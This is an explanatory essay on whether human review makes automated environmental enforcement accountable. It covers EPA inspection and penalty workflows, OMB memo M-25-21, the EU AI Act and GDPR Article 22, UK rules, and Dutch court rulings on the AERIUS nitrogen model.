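# Does human review make automated environmental enforcement accountable?

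## How automated environmental enforcement works and where people take part

Environmental enforcement means checking whether factories, farms, utilities and other polluters obey the law, and acting when they do not. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) shares this work with state agencies, which often take the lead in issuing permits and inspecting sites. Agencies in many countries now use software to pick sites to inspect, search satellite images for illegal land clearing, compare pollution reports with legal limits and write first drafts of permits. They usually promise that a person will make the final decision.

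Agencies automate mainly because they have many sites and few inspectors. Federal inspections in the US fell from nearly 22,000 in 2007 to 12,000 in 2017, according to *Innovations for environmental compliance*, a 2020 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. Almost 7,000 major facilities hold permits under the Clean Water Act, and over the eight years before the brief, between 60 and 75 percent of them reported breaking federal law. Those numbers are old, but agencies still give the same reason. *Artificial Intelligence & State Environmental Protection Agencies* (Rakouskas and Grumbles, 2026), a paper for the association of state environmental agencies, presents AI as a way for states to cope with limited resources.

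### Four uses of the software

Some systems rank sites for inspection. Canada's environment ministry, which can inspect only a small fraction of the facilities it regulates, worked with outside data scientists on an algorithm that predicts which of them are breaking the rules; in testing it did so three times more accurately than earlier methods, according to Henderson (2026), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Environmental Protection*, a longer report for the same state association. (EPA has a comparable model for hazardous waste sites.)

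Other systems detect events in images or sensor data. For instance, New York's conservation agency lists software that analyses every photo from trail cameras on state land to help officers respond and investigate.

Software can also help authorities issue penalties. In Brasil MAIS, a programme run by Brazil's federal police, AI searches satellite images for deforestation and mining, and analysts choose the response. By April 2025, the programme had led to billions of dollars in fines, seized goods and frozen assets, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *Artificial Intelligence for Environmental Crime Enforcement* (2026). A fully automated system would detect the violation, fill in the notice and send it without an analyst.

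The last use is drafting permits and reviews. South Carolina is developing a tool called Permit Pro, which writes draft renewals of minor wastewater permits for staff to correct and finalise.

The harm from a mistake depends on the automated task. A bad ranking wastes an inspector's day or leaves a polluter uninspected for another year. A bad penalty takes money from a company that then has to contest it, and a bad permit can allow too much pollution for as long as it stays in force.

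Except for the drafts, these systems mostly produce flags. A flag is an automated output that marks a site, image or document as needing attention or as probably showing a violation. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. It isn't always obvious which arrangement an agency has. Brasil MAIS sends alerts to the authorities automatically, without anyone approving them, but analysts decide what to do about them. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime counts the whole programme as human-in-the-loop. The journal editorial *Humans in the loop* defines the term more loosely, requiring only that human oversight be built into a system "at strategic points". An agency could meet that standard while most outputs took effect unread.

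### One case, from the first report to the appeal

Suppose a food plant releases treated wastewater into a river under a Clean Water Act permit, which limits what the water may contain.

The case starts with data, much of it from the plant. Pollution is diffuse and hard to trace to a single source, so US law makes many polluters monitor themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Federal Pollution Control Laws* (2026). Plant employees take the samples and file the results, and they can face penalties for falsifying them. Agency staff can add tips from workers and neighbours, satellite images or sensor readings.

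Software then scores the data. The legal text *EPA enforcement* describes a database that holds the terms of every permit and a program that checks incoming reports against them, noting violations and missing reports. A newer system might give the plant a risk score based on its history. In both cases, people do most of their work on this step in advance, when they choose the data, write the rule or train the model, and decide how high a score must be to produce a flag.

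In the next step, desk review, a person checks the flag from the office before anyone visits the site. EPA staff do record reviews of this kind, checking a facility's documents at an agency office for compliance. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ask the plant for more information, send an inspector or propose enforcement. Sometimes a visit is unnecessary because a plant's own report of a violation establishes a case against it unless the plant can rebut it. Stopping a wrong flag takes the least effort at desk review, but the reviewer sees only what the system and the files provide.

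If an inspector does go, the visit is the first time in the case that someone from the agency compares the flag with the actual plant. It typically takes one or a few days. Under EPA's *On-Site Civil Inspection Procedures* (2020), the inspector presents credentials, explains the purpose of the visit, examines the relevant parts of the plant and documents what is there, with photographs and samples as needed. Where practicable, the inspector also offers the plant's staff a share of each sample to test for themselves and a closing conference at which they can respond to any concerns. The agency must then send the plant an inspection report.

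The inspector records observations in a report, following EPA's (2018) policy for such reports, but does not decide whether the plant broke the law. Officials may later use the report, with other information, to determine compliance. Lawyers and managers review that determination and can drop the matter, ask for more evidence or start a formal action.

Most formal actions never reach a court. EPA opens more than ten administrative cases for every new civil lawsuit, and the plant's options depend heavily on the kind of administrative action it faces. A compliance order directs the plant to fix the problem. Under the Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act, officials can issue one on the basis of "any information available", without first proving anything to a neutral person. On its face, that wording could cover a flag that nobody has checked on site. Officials typically have to offer a hearing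 before they impose a fine, however. Most maximum fines are between $20,000 and $70,000 per violation, and many statutes let them add up for each day the violation lasts.

A penalty case opens with a complaint. EPA's *Practice Manual* (2026) has the terms: the EPA office that files is the complainant, and the accused company is the respondent. In one 2026 case, EPA's *In the Matter of Wego Chemical Group*, the company had thirty days to answer and the right to a formal hearing. At such a hearing both sides can present evidence and cross-examine witnesses, and EPA must show that the violation more likely happened than not. An administrative law judge, who may not investigate or prosecute, presides over the more formal hearings, and a regional officer with fewer guarantees of independence presides over the rest. The company can then ask a court to review the result. (The Supreme Court recently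 held that administrative hearings may violate the right to a jury trial, and the Congressional Research Service considers the effect on EPA's cases unsettled.)

A permit case starts with an application instead of a flag. Software can check the application for gaps and draft the conditions. A permit writer can change any of it, and the agency then grants or refuses the permit.

The formal protections in this process come late and serve the accused company. If the software never flags a polluting plant, the plant's neighbours receive no complaint and have no hearing to attend. Several statutes let them sue the polluter, but they would first have to find out about the pollution.

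### What a reviewer can get wrong

Henderson points out that a tool with a seemingly low error rate of 2 percent may still get 10,000 records wrong if it processes 500,000. The error rate among the records flagged for review can be much higher. Suppose that 1 percent of the records, 5,000 in all, show a real violation, and that the tool errs equally often on records with and without violations. It will correctly flag 4,900 violations, but it will also flag 9,900 of the 495,000 records that show none. Its *precision*, the share of flags that are correct, is 4,900 out of 14,800, or about a third, so about two-thirds of the flags the reviewer sees are wrong.

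The reviewer can make two kinds of mistake. One is to accept a wrong flag, which sends an inspector to an innocent site or, if there is no inspection, could lead to a penalty for an innocent company. The other is a *false dismissal*, in which the reviewer rejects a correct flag. If reviewers reject one in ten correct flags, 490 real violations go unpursued, and probably nobody will notice, since no one visits a site after a dismissal. Reviewers also never see the 100 violations that the tool missed, so reviewing flags more carefully won't catch them.

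Some of these errors are more likely because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what the machine misses, without adequate checking. A reviewer with this bias may approve the 9,900 wrong flags and not look for the 100 cases the machine missed.

### Why agencies promise a person

A serious argument for human review is that whether an activity is illegal often depends on local licences, customary land use, the season or informal economic practice, little of which appears in a satellite image. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime makes this point in a report based on a January 2026 workshop in Bangkok, with 26 participants from government, civil society, universities and companies, and on further consultations and reading. Two clearings can look identical from above even if only one owner has a permit, but a person who knows the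 area can tell them apart. The report would therefore leave data processing, pattern detection and prioritisation to AI, and decisions with legal or operational consequences to people. In many jurisdictions, AI outputs are also unlikely to meet the standards for evidence in court any time soon, so someone has to turn an AI flag into proof anyway.

The state agencies' argument is more about authority. Rakouskas and Grumbles want a human "at the helm" who is responsible for approving final products and decisions. They worry about "black box" commercial models and hold that AI cannot replace the expertise, regulatory judgment or public accountability of agency staff. They also advise agencies to document their use of AI for the companies they regulate and for the public. Henderson makes a more cautious claim, that human involvement and checkpoints "may mitigate" the risks.

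The argument from local knowledge is persuasive, but the evidence that review works in practice is much weaker. The Bangkok report concludes that human oversight is essential, based on case studies of programmes that had human reviewers and reported good results. None of these studies compares the same system with and without its reviewers. Deforestation fell after Brasil MAIS began, but the cause could have been the satellites, the analysts, better coordination among the nearly 730 institutions connected to the programme, or something else. The report recommends that donors fund independent field evaluations, which would help.

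Besides automation bias, the report lists the risks of alert fatigue, when the volume of flags overwhelms analysts, and tunnel vision, when investigators look only where the system points. It also notes that agencies often bring in AI because they are short of staff, and so will struggle to review the output properly. Brasil MAIS generates tens of thousands of alerts a month. The report recommends training, clear workflows, audit trails and a real ability to override the system, all of which take staff time.

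### The parts of accountability

"Accountability" can refer to many good qualities in government, so testing for it requires a narrower definition. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or agency, and a forum, such as a court, an auditor or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For an environmental agency, this means that an identifiable official must explain a decision to someone who can question it, correct it and impose consequences.

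There must be a named decision-maker, but one can be hard to identify because so many people contribute to an official decision that outsiders cannot tell who did what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Automation involves even more people. A vendor may have built the model, an agency analyst set the threshold, a reviewer accepted the flag, an inspector written the report and a lawyer signed the complaint. A forum can get around this by holding the whole agency or its top official responsible. That may be enough to cancel a fine, but it won't reveal which of these people failed to check.

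The decision-maker must give reasons. A high risk score can explain why an inspector came to this plant rather than another, but it does not show that the plant broke the law.

Accountability also requires a forum with the power to ask questions. Publishing information is useful but does not meet this condition because, as Bovens notes, transparency does not necessarily involve scrutiny by anyone in particular. An agency could post its algorithm online and never have to answer questions about it.

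Finally, there must be a remedy. Bovens describes consequences for the actor that range from bad publicity to formal sanctions, and he includes the forum's power to block or amend the decision. That last power matters most to the people affected, such as a wrongly accused company that wants its fine cancelled or a neighbour of an overlooked polluter who wants an inspection.

A contested EPA fine involves an identified complainant, written allegations, a hearing and a judge who can reject the case, but a decision to dismiss a flag during desk review may involve none of these.

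### Two separate questions

Supporters of human review tend to promise both better decisions and accountability, and some official definitions also combine the two. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as "effective" when it improves outcomes, including the quality, reliability and accountability of decisions. It is better to assess the two claims separately, because each requires different evidence.

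To find out whether human review improves decisions, someone has to count the errors made with and without it. CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, warns that human intervention can worsen an automated system's results, because people either accept its suggestions blindly or reject them on principle. Much depends on how an agency sets up the review. EDPS (2026) makes this point in a checklist and also calls for stricter oversight where the risk to people is higher.

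To test whether human review makes an agency answerable, we can check a single decision for a named decision-maker, stated reasons, a forum for challenging it and a remedy. Human involvement does not guarantee any of these, and the EDPS cautions that organisations should not use it to deflect accountability for what the system does.

An agency can be good at catching errors but not answerable for its decisions, or the reverse. If an analyst removes wrong flags but keeps no record of why, the decisions improve, but outsiders cannot question them. If an official signs every penalty notice unread but has to defend each one before a judge, the official catches no errors, yet a wrongly fined company knows whom to challenge and can get its money back.

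## Which rules require a human decision-maker, and which systems they miss

When an environmental agency promises that a person will make the final decision, it often goes further than the law requires. Canada has one of the plainer rules. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), its directive on automated decision-making requires federal institutions to have a human make the final decision whenever a system falls in the two highest impact levels. The rules in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom are less direct. Each applies only to certain systems or decisions, and many environmental uses are not covered.

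### The US "principal basis" test

The US rule is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memo usually called M-25-21. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued it in April 2025 to replace a Biden-era memo, M-24-10. Most of its safeguards apply only to *high-impact AI*, meaning AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on civil rights, civil liberties or privacy; access to programmes such as housing and employment; access to critical government resources or services; human health and safety; critical infrastructure or public safety; or strategic assets.

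The environment is no longer on that list. M-24-10's category of "safety-impacting" AI included AI that could significantly affect the "climate or environment", as the law firm Mintz (2024) summarised it. Software that affects the environment must now qualify on other grounds, most plausibly its effect on human health. That effect is easy enough to show in cases of toxic waste near homes, but much harder in cases of illegal clearing in a remote forest.

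A fine on a company may not qualify either. The definition covers effects on the civil rights, civil liberties and privacy of an "entity", and on its access to programmes and services. An agency could argue that a fine affects civil rights because it takes property, or it could decide that a fine is only a financial loss and falls outside the definition.

OMB also lists purposes for which it presumes that AI is high-impact. The list includes enforcing trade sanctions and deciding penalties in benefit programmes, but not environmental inspections, penalties or permits as such. The nearest entry concerns the transport, safety, design, development or use of hazardous chemicals. An official who thinks a listed use is not high-impact has to explain why in writing, but an agency can classify an unlisted use as not high-impact without giving a reason.

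The memo binds only federal agencies, so it doesn't cover South Carolina's permit-drafting tool, New York's trail cameras, or the rest of the states' permitting and inspection work. It also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The program that compares a food plant's wastewater reports with its permit limits would therefore probably not count as AI, even if it sent penalty notices by itself.

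### Seven safeguards, with exemptions

An agency with a high-impact use must do seven things:

1. Test the AI before deployment, in a way that reflects how it will perform in the real world.
2. Complete an impact assessment. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the system reviews it, and a named individual signs to accept the risk.
3. Monitor the AI for poor performance and harm.
4. Train the people who operate it to interpret its output and act on it.
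5. Ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases", with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give affected individuals a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

Vought does not define "suitable" oversight. The memo does not require a person to approve each output, or specify how much time and information a reviewer needs or how many errors they should catch. In a footnote, Vought accepts that an automatic safety mechanism may have to act before anyone can approve the action. M-24-10 was somewhat firmer because, according to LexBlog, it required agencies to identify the decisions that AI could not make without human oversight.

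The memo's definition of high-impact AI covers effects on "an individual or entity", but the memo offers human review and an appeal only to "individuals". Read literally, this excludes the company that owns our food plant. The exclusion hardly matters if EPA fines the company, because the company can already ask for a hearing. It matters more if a faulty risk score sends inspectors back to the plant every year, because there is no penalty to contest. In any case, the memo states that it creates no rights for the public, so neither the company nor the plant's neighbours can enforce it.

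Pilots are exempt from all seven practices if they are small and short and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The agency should still apply the practices where practicable, and people who interact with the AI should be able to opt out "when possible". *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), which compares the two memos, identifies this exemption as new. It fits enforcement badly because a pilot that ranks sites still leads to actual inspections, and an agency is unlikely to let a polluter opt out of being inspected.

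The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that the practice would increase overall risk or would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB, publish a summary and recertify the waiver every year. When FedScoop reviewed the inventories in April 2026 for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Energy Department was one of the only agencies with a waiver in use. Agencies don't need a waiver for tools they decide aren't high-impact.

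### How EPA classifies its own tools

At EPA, a governance board chaired by the deputy administrator and a subcommittee of the agency's data governance committee make that decision. They work from the descriptions that staff submit for the agency's AI inventory, and the subcommittee interviews the contact person if a description lacks enough detail, according to *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Maslin, 2025). Maslin, EPA's chief AI officer, decides whether to grant waivers and can shut down a system that breaks the rules.

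EPA first released its 2025 *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* in February 2026 and has updated it since. *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making*, a law firm's analysis published in National Law Review in late April 2026, counts 82 numbered items, not all of them public. Two are high-impact, and EPA presumed a third to be high-impact but did not classify it that way.

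The only deployed high-impact tool helps EPA decide which large generators of hazardous waste to inspect and pursue. Its developers trained it on past compliance data, and EPA expects it to save staff time and find more violators. EPA seems right to label the tool high-impact, even though people make every later decision in a case. The agency evidently regards the tool's ranking as a principal basis for a significant decision, presumably the choice of whom to inspect.

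The second high-impact tool is not yet deployed. It would search documents, photos, videos and leases for violations of the rules on lead paint in renovations and rented homes. Here, too, EPA chose the stricter label while saying that officials will make the final determination.

BriefCam, the tool that EPA presumed to be high-impact but did not classify that way, picks out segments of surveillance video for the agency's criminal investigators. Because EPA lists it as a pilot, it could have qualified for an exemption even with the high-impact label.

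EPA's reasoning is less convincing for a pilot in its Region 8 office, where generative AI summarises public comments and drafts replies. EPA says the AI's output is not the "principal basis" for decisions, so the pilot is not high-impact. But if a summary leaves out a resident's objection, the official making the decision may never learn that anyone raised it.

Systems labeled high-impact have not always had the required safeguards either. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the seven practices in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. Days after the deadline, the hazardous waste tool had not met all the requirements, according to FedScoop, and EPA said it was still confirming the status of its AI uses. At the same time, EPA removed the high-impact label from a records management tool.

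### Whether a human reviewer lets a tool escape

M-25-21 seems to prevent an agency from avoiding the high-impact label just by putting a person at the end of the process, because a use of AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". But a footnote adds that AI can be part of a sensitive decision without being a principal basis for it, so an agency can argue that its official, not the software, supplied the principal basis.

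In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, endorsed a version of this argument. OPM wrote that if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the AI-assisted work, "the output generally does not serve as a principal basis" (quoted in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026). It added that oversight alone does not exempt a tool, and that the official's review has to give the decision its own justification. The guidance concerns hiring, but Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, told FedScoop that a number of agencies already reason similarly.

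OPM's view has some merit. Suppose software flags our food plant, and an EPA official then finds the violation in the plant's laboratory results. The case now rests on those results, and the flag did no more than a neighbour's tip would have. If every tool that contributed to a decision needed an impact assessment, agencies would spend a lot of time assessing trivial software.

This argument is circular. The agency avoids the safeguards by asserting that its officials review the output independently, but those safeguards include the testing, training and monitoring that could show whether the review is independent. An official with automation bias may sincerely believe that it was.

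OPM's reasoning also works only for outputs that somebody reviews. If software ranks 10,000 sites and inspectors visit the top 200, nobody examines the other 9,800, and the ranking is almost the only basis for not inspecting them, however carefully officials check the 200. Vought recognises this kind of risk in a passage about AI that "silently declines to take an action". An agency that considers only the flags its staff review would miss this risk.

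Two groups have tried to count how many federal AI uses lost their label when the rules changed. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched over 1,000 uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had earlier labeled rights- or safety-impacting, 175 became high-impact and 32 did not. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) matched the entries by a different method and found that 44 of 272 had lost their label, most with no explanation or only a template sentence.

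Both counts come to about one in six, so the argument has not removed every use from the category, and some of the changes may have been correct. But neither count can include a tool that never had the label, and a new environmental tool is more likely to be in that group. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that another 110 uses across the government were, like BriefCam, presumed to be high-impact but judged not to be. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That is the better question for enforcement, even if it means more paperwork, because whether a case is opened can depend on whether the tool raises a flag.

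The public record contains little information about the human reviewers themselves. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has nine questions about safeguards, which agencies must answer only for deployed high-impact uses. The questions cover topics such as testing, training, fail-safes and appeals, but not who reviews the output or how often that person rejects it. Brookings found that agencies had left out some of the required information for more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses. Agencies reported having established operator training for fewer than one in five high-impact uses, according to Das and colleagues, and rarely explained how officials weighed the AI's output against other evidence.

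Drafting tools can be even harder to find. OMB lets an agency report "generating first drafts of documents" once for the whole organisation, unless a particular use is high-impact, so a tool that drafts pollution permits might not be listed separately.

### What the EU's AI Act asks of an overseer

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is much more specific about oversight. Under Article 14, the developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to:

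- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system, which here would be the environmental agency, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

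This describes a capable reviewer far better than the word "suitable" does, but it mostly concerns what the overseer is able to do. An agency could comply with a human on the loop who can override the system but almost never does. A reviewer who has heard of automation bias may also still be prone to it.

The bigger limitation is that Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. These are AI in certain regulated products and the uses listed in Annex III of the Act under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Annex III does not list environmental inspections, administrative penalties or permits. A few entries come close. The critical infrastructure entry mentions the water supply, but it concerns safety components used in running it, such as software that helps to control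 a waterworks. The entry on public services concerns people's eligibility for benefits and essential help, not a factory's permit to discharge waste. The justice entry covers tools for courts, not for agency officials.

Criminal enforcement differs because the law enforcement heading covers several tools used by or for authorities that investigate or prosecute crimes, which can include an environmental agency with criminal powers. AI that profiles suspected waste traffickers would generally be high-risk, but AI that scores waste companies would generally not be, because the entries on profiling and on the risk of offending refer to natural persons (human beings, not companies). A tool that evaluates the reliability of evidence in a criminal investigation is on the list whether the suspect is a person or a company. Software that only spots a possible dump in a satellite image probably isn't,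 because it finds evidence rather than evaluating it. The same spill can therefore lead to different duties depending on whether a country treats it as a crime or an administrative offence.

Under Article 6, even a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. This exemption resembles the "principal basis" argument but has a firmer limit, because a listed system that profiles natural persons is always high-risk.

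These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### A farmer, a driver and a chemical company

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A decision is *solely automated* if it is made without meaningful human involvement. *Rubber-stamping*, in which a person formally approves a decision without examining the matter, does not count. According to guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

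Article 22 has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. An environmental agency would normally need the last. The authorising law must contain suitable safeguards, but the article explicitly requires a right to human intervention only for the contract and consent exceptions. A country could therefore authorise automatic fines and has some freedom to decide which safeguards to attach.

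These rules concern natural persons. Suppose that software compares satellite images with land records and fines a farmer for ploughing a protected strip, and that nobody checks the result. If the farmer owns the business personally, the data concern an identifiable person and the fine has a legal effect, so Article 22 applies. The agency then needs either a law authorising the automated decision or an official who really decides. If the farm is a limited company and the fine is addressed to the company, Article 22 generally does not apply, even if the software makes the same mistake about the same field.

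A driver who gets an automatic fine for entering a low-emission zone is also protected, but a delivery firm fined for one of its cars is not. If the country treats the offence as criminal, a separate EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive, may apply instead of the GDPR. Its Article 11 is similar and expressly requires at least a right to human intervention.

Article 22 of the GDPR protects only individuals, so under the GDPR software could fine a chemical company millions of euros with no human involved. The company would have to rely on ordinary administrative law and the courts. The polluters that face the largest fines are therefore the least likely to have Article 22's protection. The company's neighbours don't have it either when software decides not to inspect the plant, because that decision is not about them.

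A flag will usually fall outside Article 22 as well, because being chosen for inspection rarely has a legal or similarly significant effect. However, the EU's highest court ruled in the SCHUFA case that a score can itself be a decision when others rely on it heavily. As with the US test, Article 22's safeguards no longer apply once a person is meaningfully involved, so whether they apply depends largely on how "meaningful" is defined.

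### The UK's statutory definition

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling.

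The Act sets no minimum for the reviewer's time, information or authority, but it lets the government specify by regulation when human involvement is or is not meaningful. A minister could therefore settle a disputed arrangement without a new Act.

The Act also allows most significant automated decisions without one of the exceptions they used to need. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. If a farmer in England gets an automatic fine, a person may therefore become involved only after the decision, and only if the farmer asks. A farming company still has no protection under these articles.

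The table compares the four rules across the four uses of the software: ranking sites, detecting events, issuing penalties and drafting permits.

| Rule | Who is protected | What the human must do | Which uses it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Individuals and, for some interests, entities; appeals for individuals only; no enforceable rights | Provide "suitable" oversight, which the memo does not define | Federal agencies only. Ranking, in the case of EPA's hazardous waste tool; detection, penalties and permit drafts if the agency considers the output a principal basis for a significant decision |
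| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People whose health, safety or fundamental rights a high-risk system could harm | Be able to understand, question, override and stop the system | None of the four in administrative enforcement; some profiling and evidence tools in criminal cases, from December 2027 |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Natural persons | Take a meaningful part in the decision, unless an exception applies | Automatic penalties and permit refusals for individuals; rarely ranking or detection; not drafts that an official really reviews |
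| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Natural persons | Take a meaningful part in the decision or, if it is solely automated, intervene when the person asks | The same as the EU GDPR, but most automatic decisions are lawful with safeguards |

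## How courts judge whether an official really decided

European data protection law calls for "meaningful" human involvement and US policy calls for "suitable" oversight, but judges can't tell from either word what to look for when someone complains that software made the decision. Some judges ask whether an official thought about the case at all, or how closely the official followed the software. Others ask whether the agency gave good reasons, or whether outsiders could check the model. The fullest environmental example is a dispute about Dutch livestock farms, in which the judges focused on the model.

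### The Dutch nitrogen permits

Manure gives off ammonia, which drifts and settles as nitrogen, often far from the farm. Too much nitrogen damages bogs and heaths. Natura 2000 is the EU's network of protected nature sites, and 118 of its 162 Dutch areas had too much nitrogen. EU law lets an authority approve a project that may significantly affect such a site only if the authority is certain that the project will not harm the site. Proving this separately for each farm, road or housing estate was so complicated and expensive that permits had stalled.

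In July 2015 the government switched to a single assessment for the whole country. It forecast how far nitrogen pollution would fall and allocated part of the expected fall in advance as room for new projects. A software package called AERIUS did the calculations and tracked how much room was left. Regulations required anyone who wanted to expand a farm to enter the details in AERIUS Calculator, which worked out how much nitrogen would land on each protected site. If the result was no more than 0.05 moles per hectare per year, the farmer could go ahead without telling anyone. Up to 1 mole, the farmer normally only had to notify the authorities. Anything higher required a permit, and the software showed whether enough room was left to grant one.

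A local conservation group, the Werkgroep Behoud de Peel, challenged permits that the province of Noord-Brabant had granted to six farms near two peat bogs. One permit was for a new farm with 300 dairy cows and 320 pigs. The case reached the Raad van State (2017), or Council of State, the highest court for most disputes with the Dutch government.

The court accepted that AERIUS made decisions more efficient, but warned that outsiders could experience it as a "black box". A group that cannot see where the numbers come from cannot check them, which puts it at a disadvantage against the government in court. The court therefore required the responsible ministers to publish their choices, data and assumptions in full, in time, on their own initiative and in a form outsiders could use. Objectors or their experts must be able to check this material and dispute it with reasons, and the judge must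 be able to use it to test whether the permit is lawful.

The government had already put 190 factsheets online, but the court still found many gaps. For example:

- The forecast assumed that nitrogen pollution would keep falling, although the measured concentration of ammonia in the air had not fallen since 2000. The documents did not explain how the forecasters had allowed for this.
- The calculations behind the 0.05 threshold were missing.
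- AERIUS used percentages for how many farmers would give up farming, and nobody could show how the provinces had arrived at them.
- The ministers called their assumption of 2.5 percent annual economic growth a safety buffer, but the programme did not state what growth they actually expected, so it was impossible to tell how big the buffer was.

The ministers had picked the growth figure partly to leave as much room as possible for economic development. That is a political choice, even though it appears in the model as a number. Ziaja, a legal scholar, argues more generally in *How Algorithm Assisted Decision Making Is Influencing Environmental Law and Climate Adaptation* (2021) that environmental models can look neutral while containing hidden values that affect who gains and who loses. A permit officer who checked every entry for a farm would still not have noticed the choice behind the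 growth figure, because the figure came with the software.

This is why the province's approval did not settle the matter. Officials had formally decided on every permit, but they had to use AERIUS and could rely on the national assessment for everything related to nitrogen. In court, the province defended the figures but repeatedly failed to show what they were based on. The court required ministers to make the disclosures because they had made the important choices.

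The judges were much less interested in what individual officials had been thinking. The neighbouring province of Limburg also had to agree to the permits, and it had announced that four weeks of silence would count as agreement in standard nitrogen cases. The conservation group objected that silence is not consent. The court accepted the arrangement, although it meant Limburg could agree to a permit that nobody there had opened.

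In 2017 the court paused the group's case without cancelling the permits, so that it could ask the EU's Court of Justice about the whole programme. It told the ministers to repair the gaps in the meantime. In May 2019 the court ruled that the programme could not support any permits, because the assessment relied on uncertain future improvements.

### How much disclosure is enough

Benhadi (2017), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht* (automated decision-making in environmental and planning law), traces the duty to disclose to earlier disputes about noise. In a 2015 case on the Groningen ring road, the minister argued that opponents could have made an appointment to view the data in the noise model. The court rejected this because the noise report did not mention the possibility. Benhadi also warns that the software's programming can matter as much as the data people enter.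 In another noise case, a user had entered a correction that the rules did not allow, and the program had automatically ignored it, so someone who saw only the inputs would have misjudged the result.

The Raad van State (2018) set out the limits of the duty in a case about the Blankenburg link, a new motorway west of Rotterdam. The minister had used AERIUS Calculator to estimate the nitrogen from its traffic, and Natuurmonumenten, a conservation association, wanted the inputs. The court distinguished the data entered for a particular project, such as traffic volumes and speed limits, from the standard data built into the program, such as weather conditions and background pollution. The minister must explain the project-specific choices in or with the decision, without waiting for a request. Opponents have to ask for the standard data and the full input files, in good time and as specifically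 as they can.

Natuurmonumenten lost on this point because the minister had explained the choices in published studies. The minister handed over the full input files, about 1,500 pages of maps and tables, six days before the hearing, which was too late for the court to add them to the case. The court did not blame the minister, because Natuurmonumenten had made clear only ten days earlier that it wanted the files.

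The distinction is sensible, since permits don't each need their own copy of the national weather data. But it leaves a lot of work to objectors, who need an expert, enough time and a good idea of what to ask for. Even a valid criticism of the method may not succeed. Natuurmonumenten also argued that model estimates need a margin for uncertainty, and the court replied that the minister was obliged to use AERIUS and that the prescribed method has no such margin. The official who signs the decision can't change a compulsory model, so an objector who finds a flaw in it has to persuade a judge or the people who wrote the rules.

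### When a score is itself a decision

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, has looked instead at how much weight people give to the software's output. Its 2023 judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* is usually called SCHUFA, after the private German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, known as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. OQ asked for the data behind her score. SCHUFA described its methods in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

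The question was whether SCHUFA had made a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts such decisions. The Court went through three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The Court read this word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, in this case the probability that someone will repay a loan.
2. It must be based solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed this, because SCHUFA produced its scores automatically from personal data.
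3. It must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The German court had found that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. A bank that "draws strongly" on the score in this way gives the score itself a significant effect.

The score was therefore a decision in its own right, although the bank still had to make its own.

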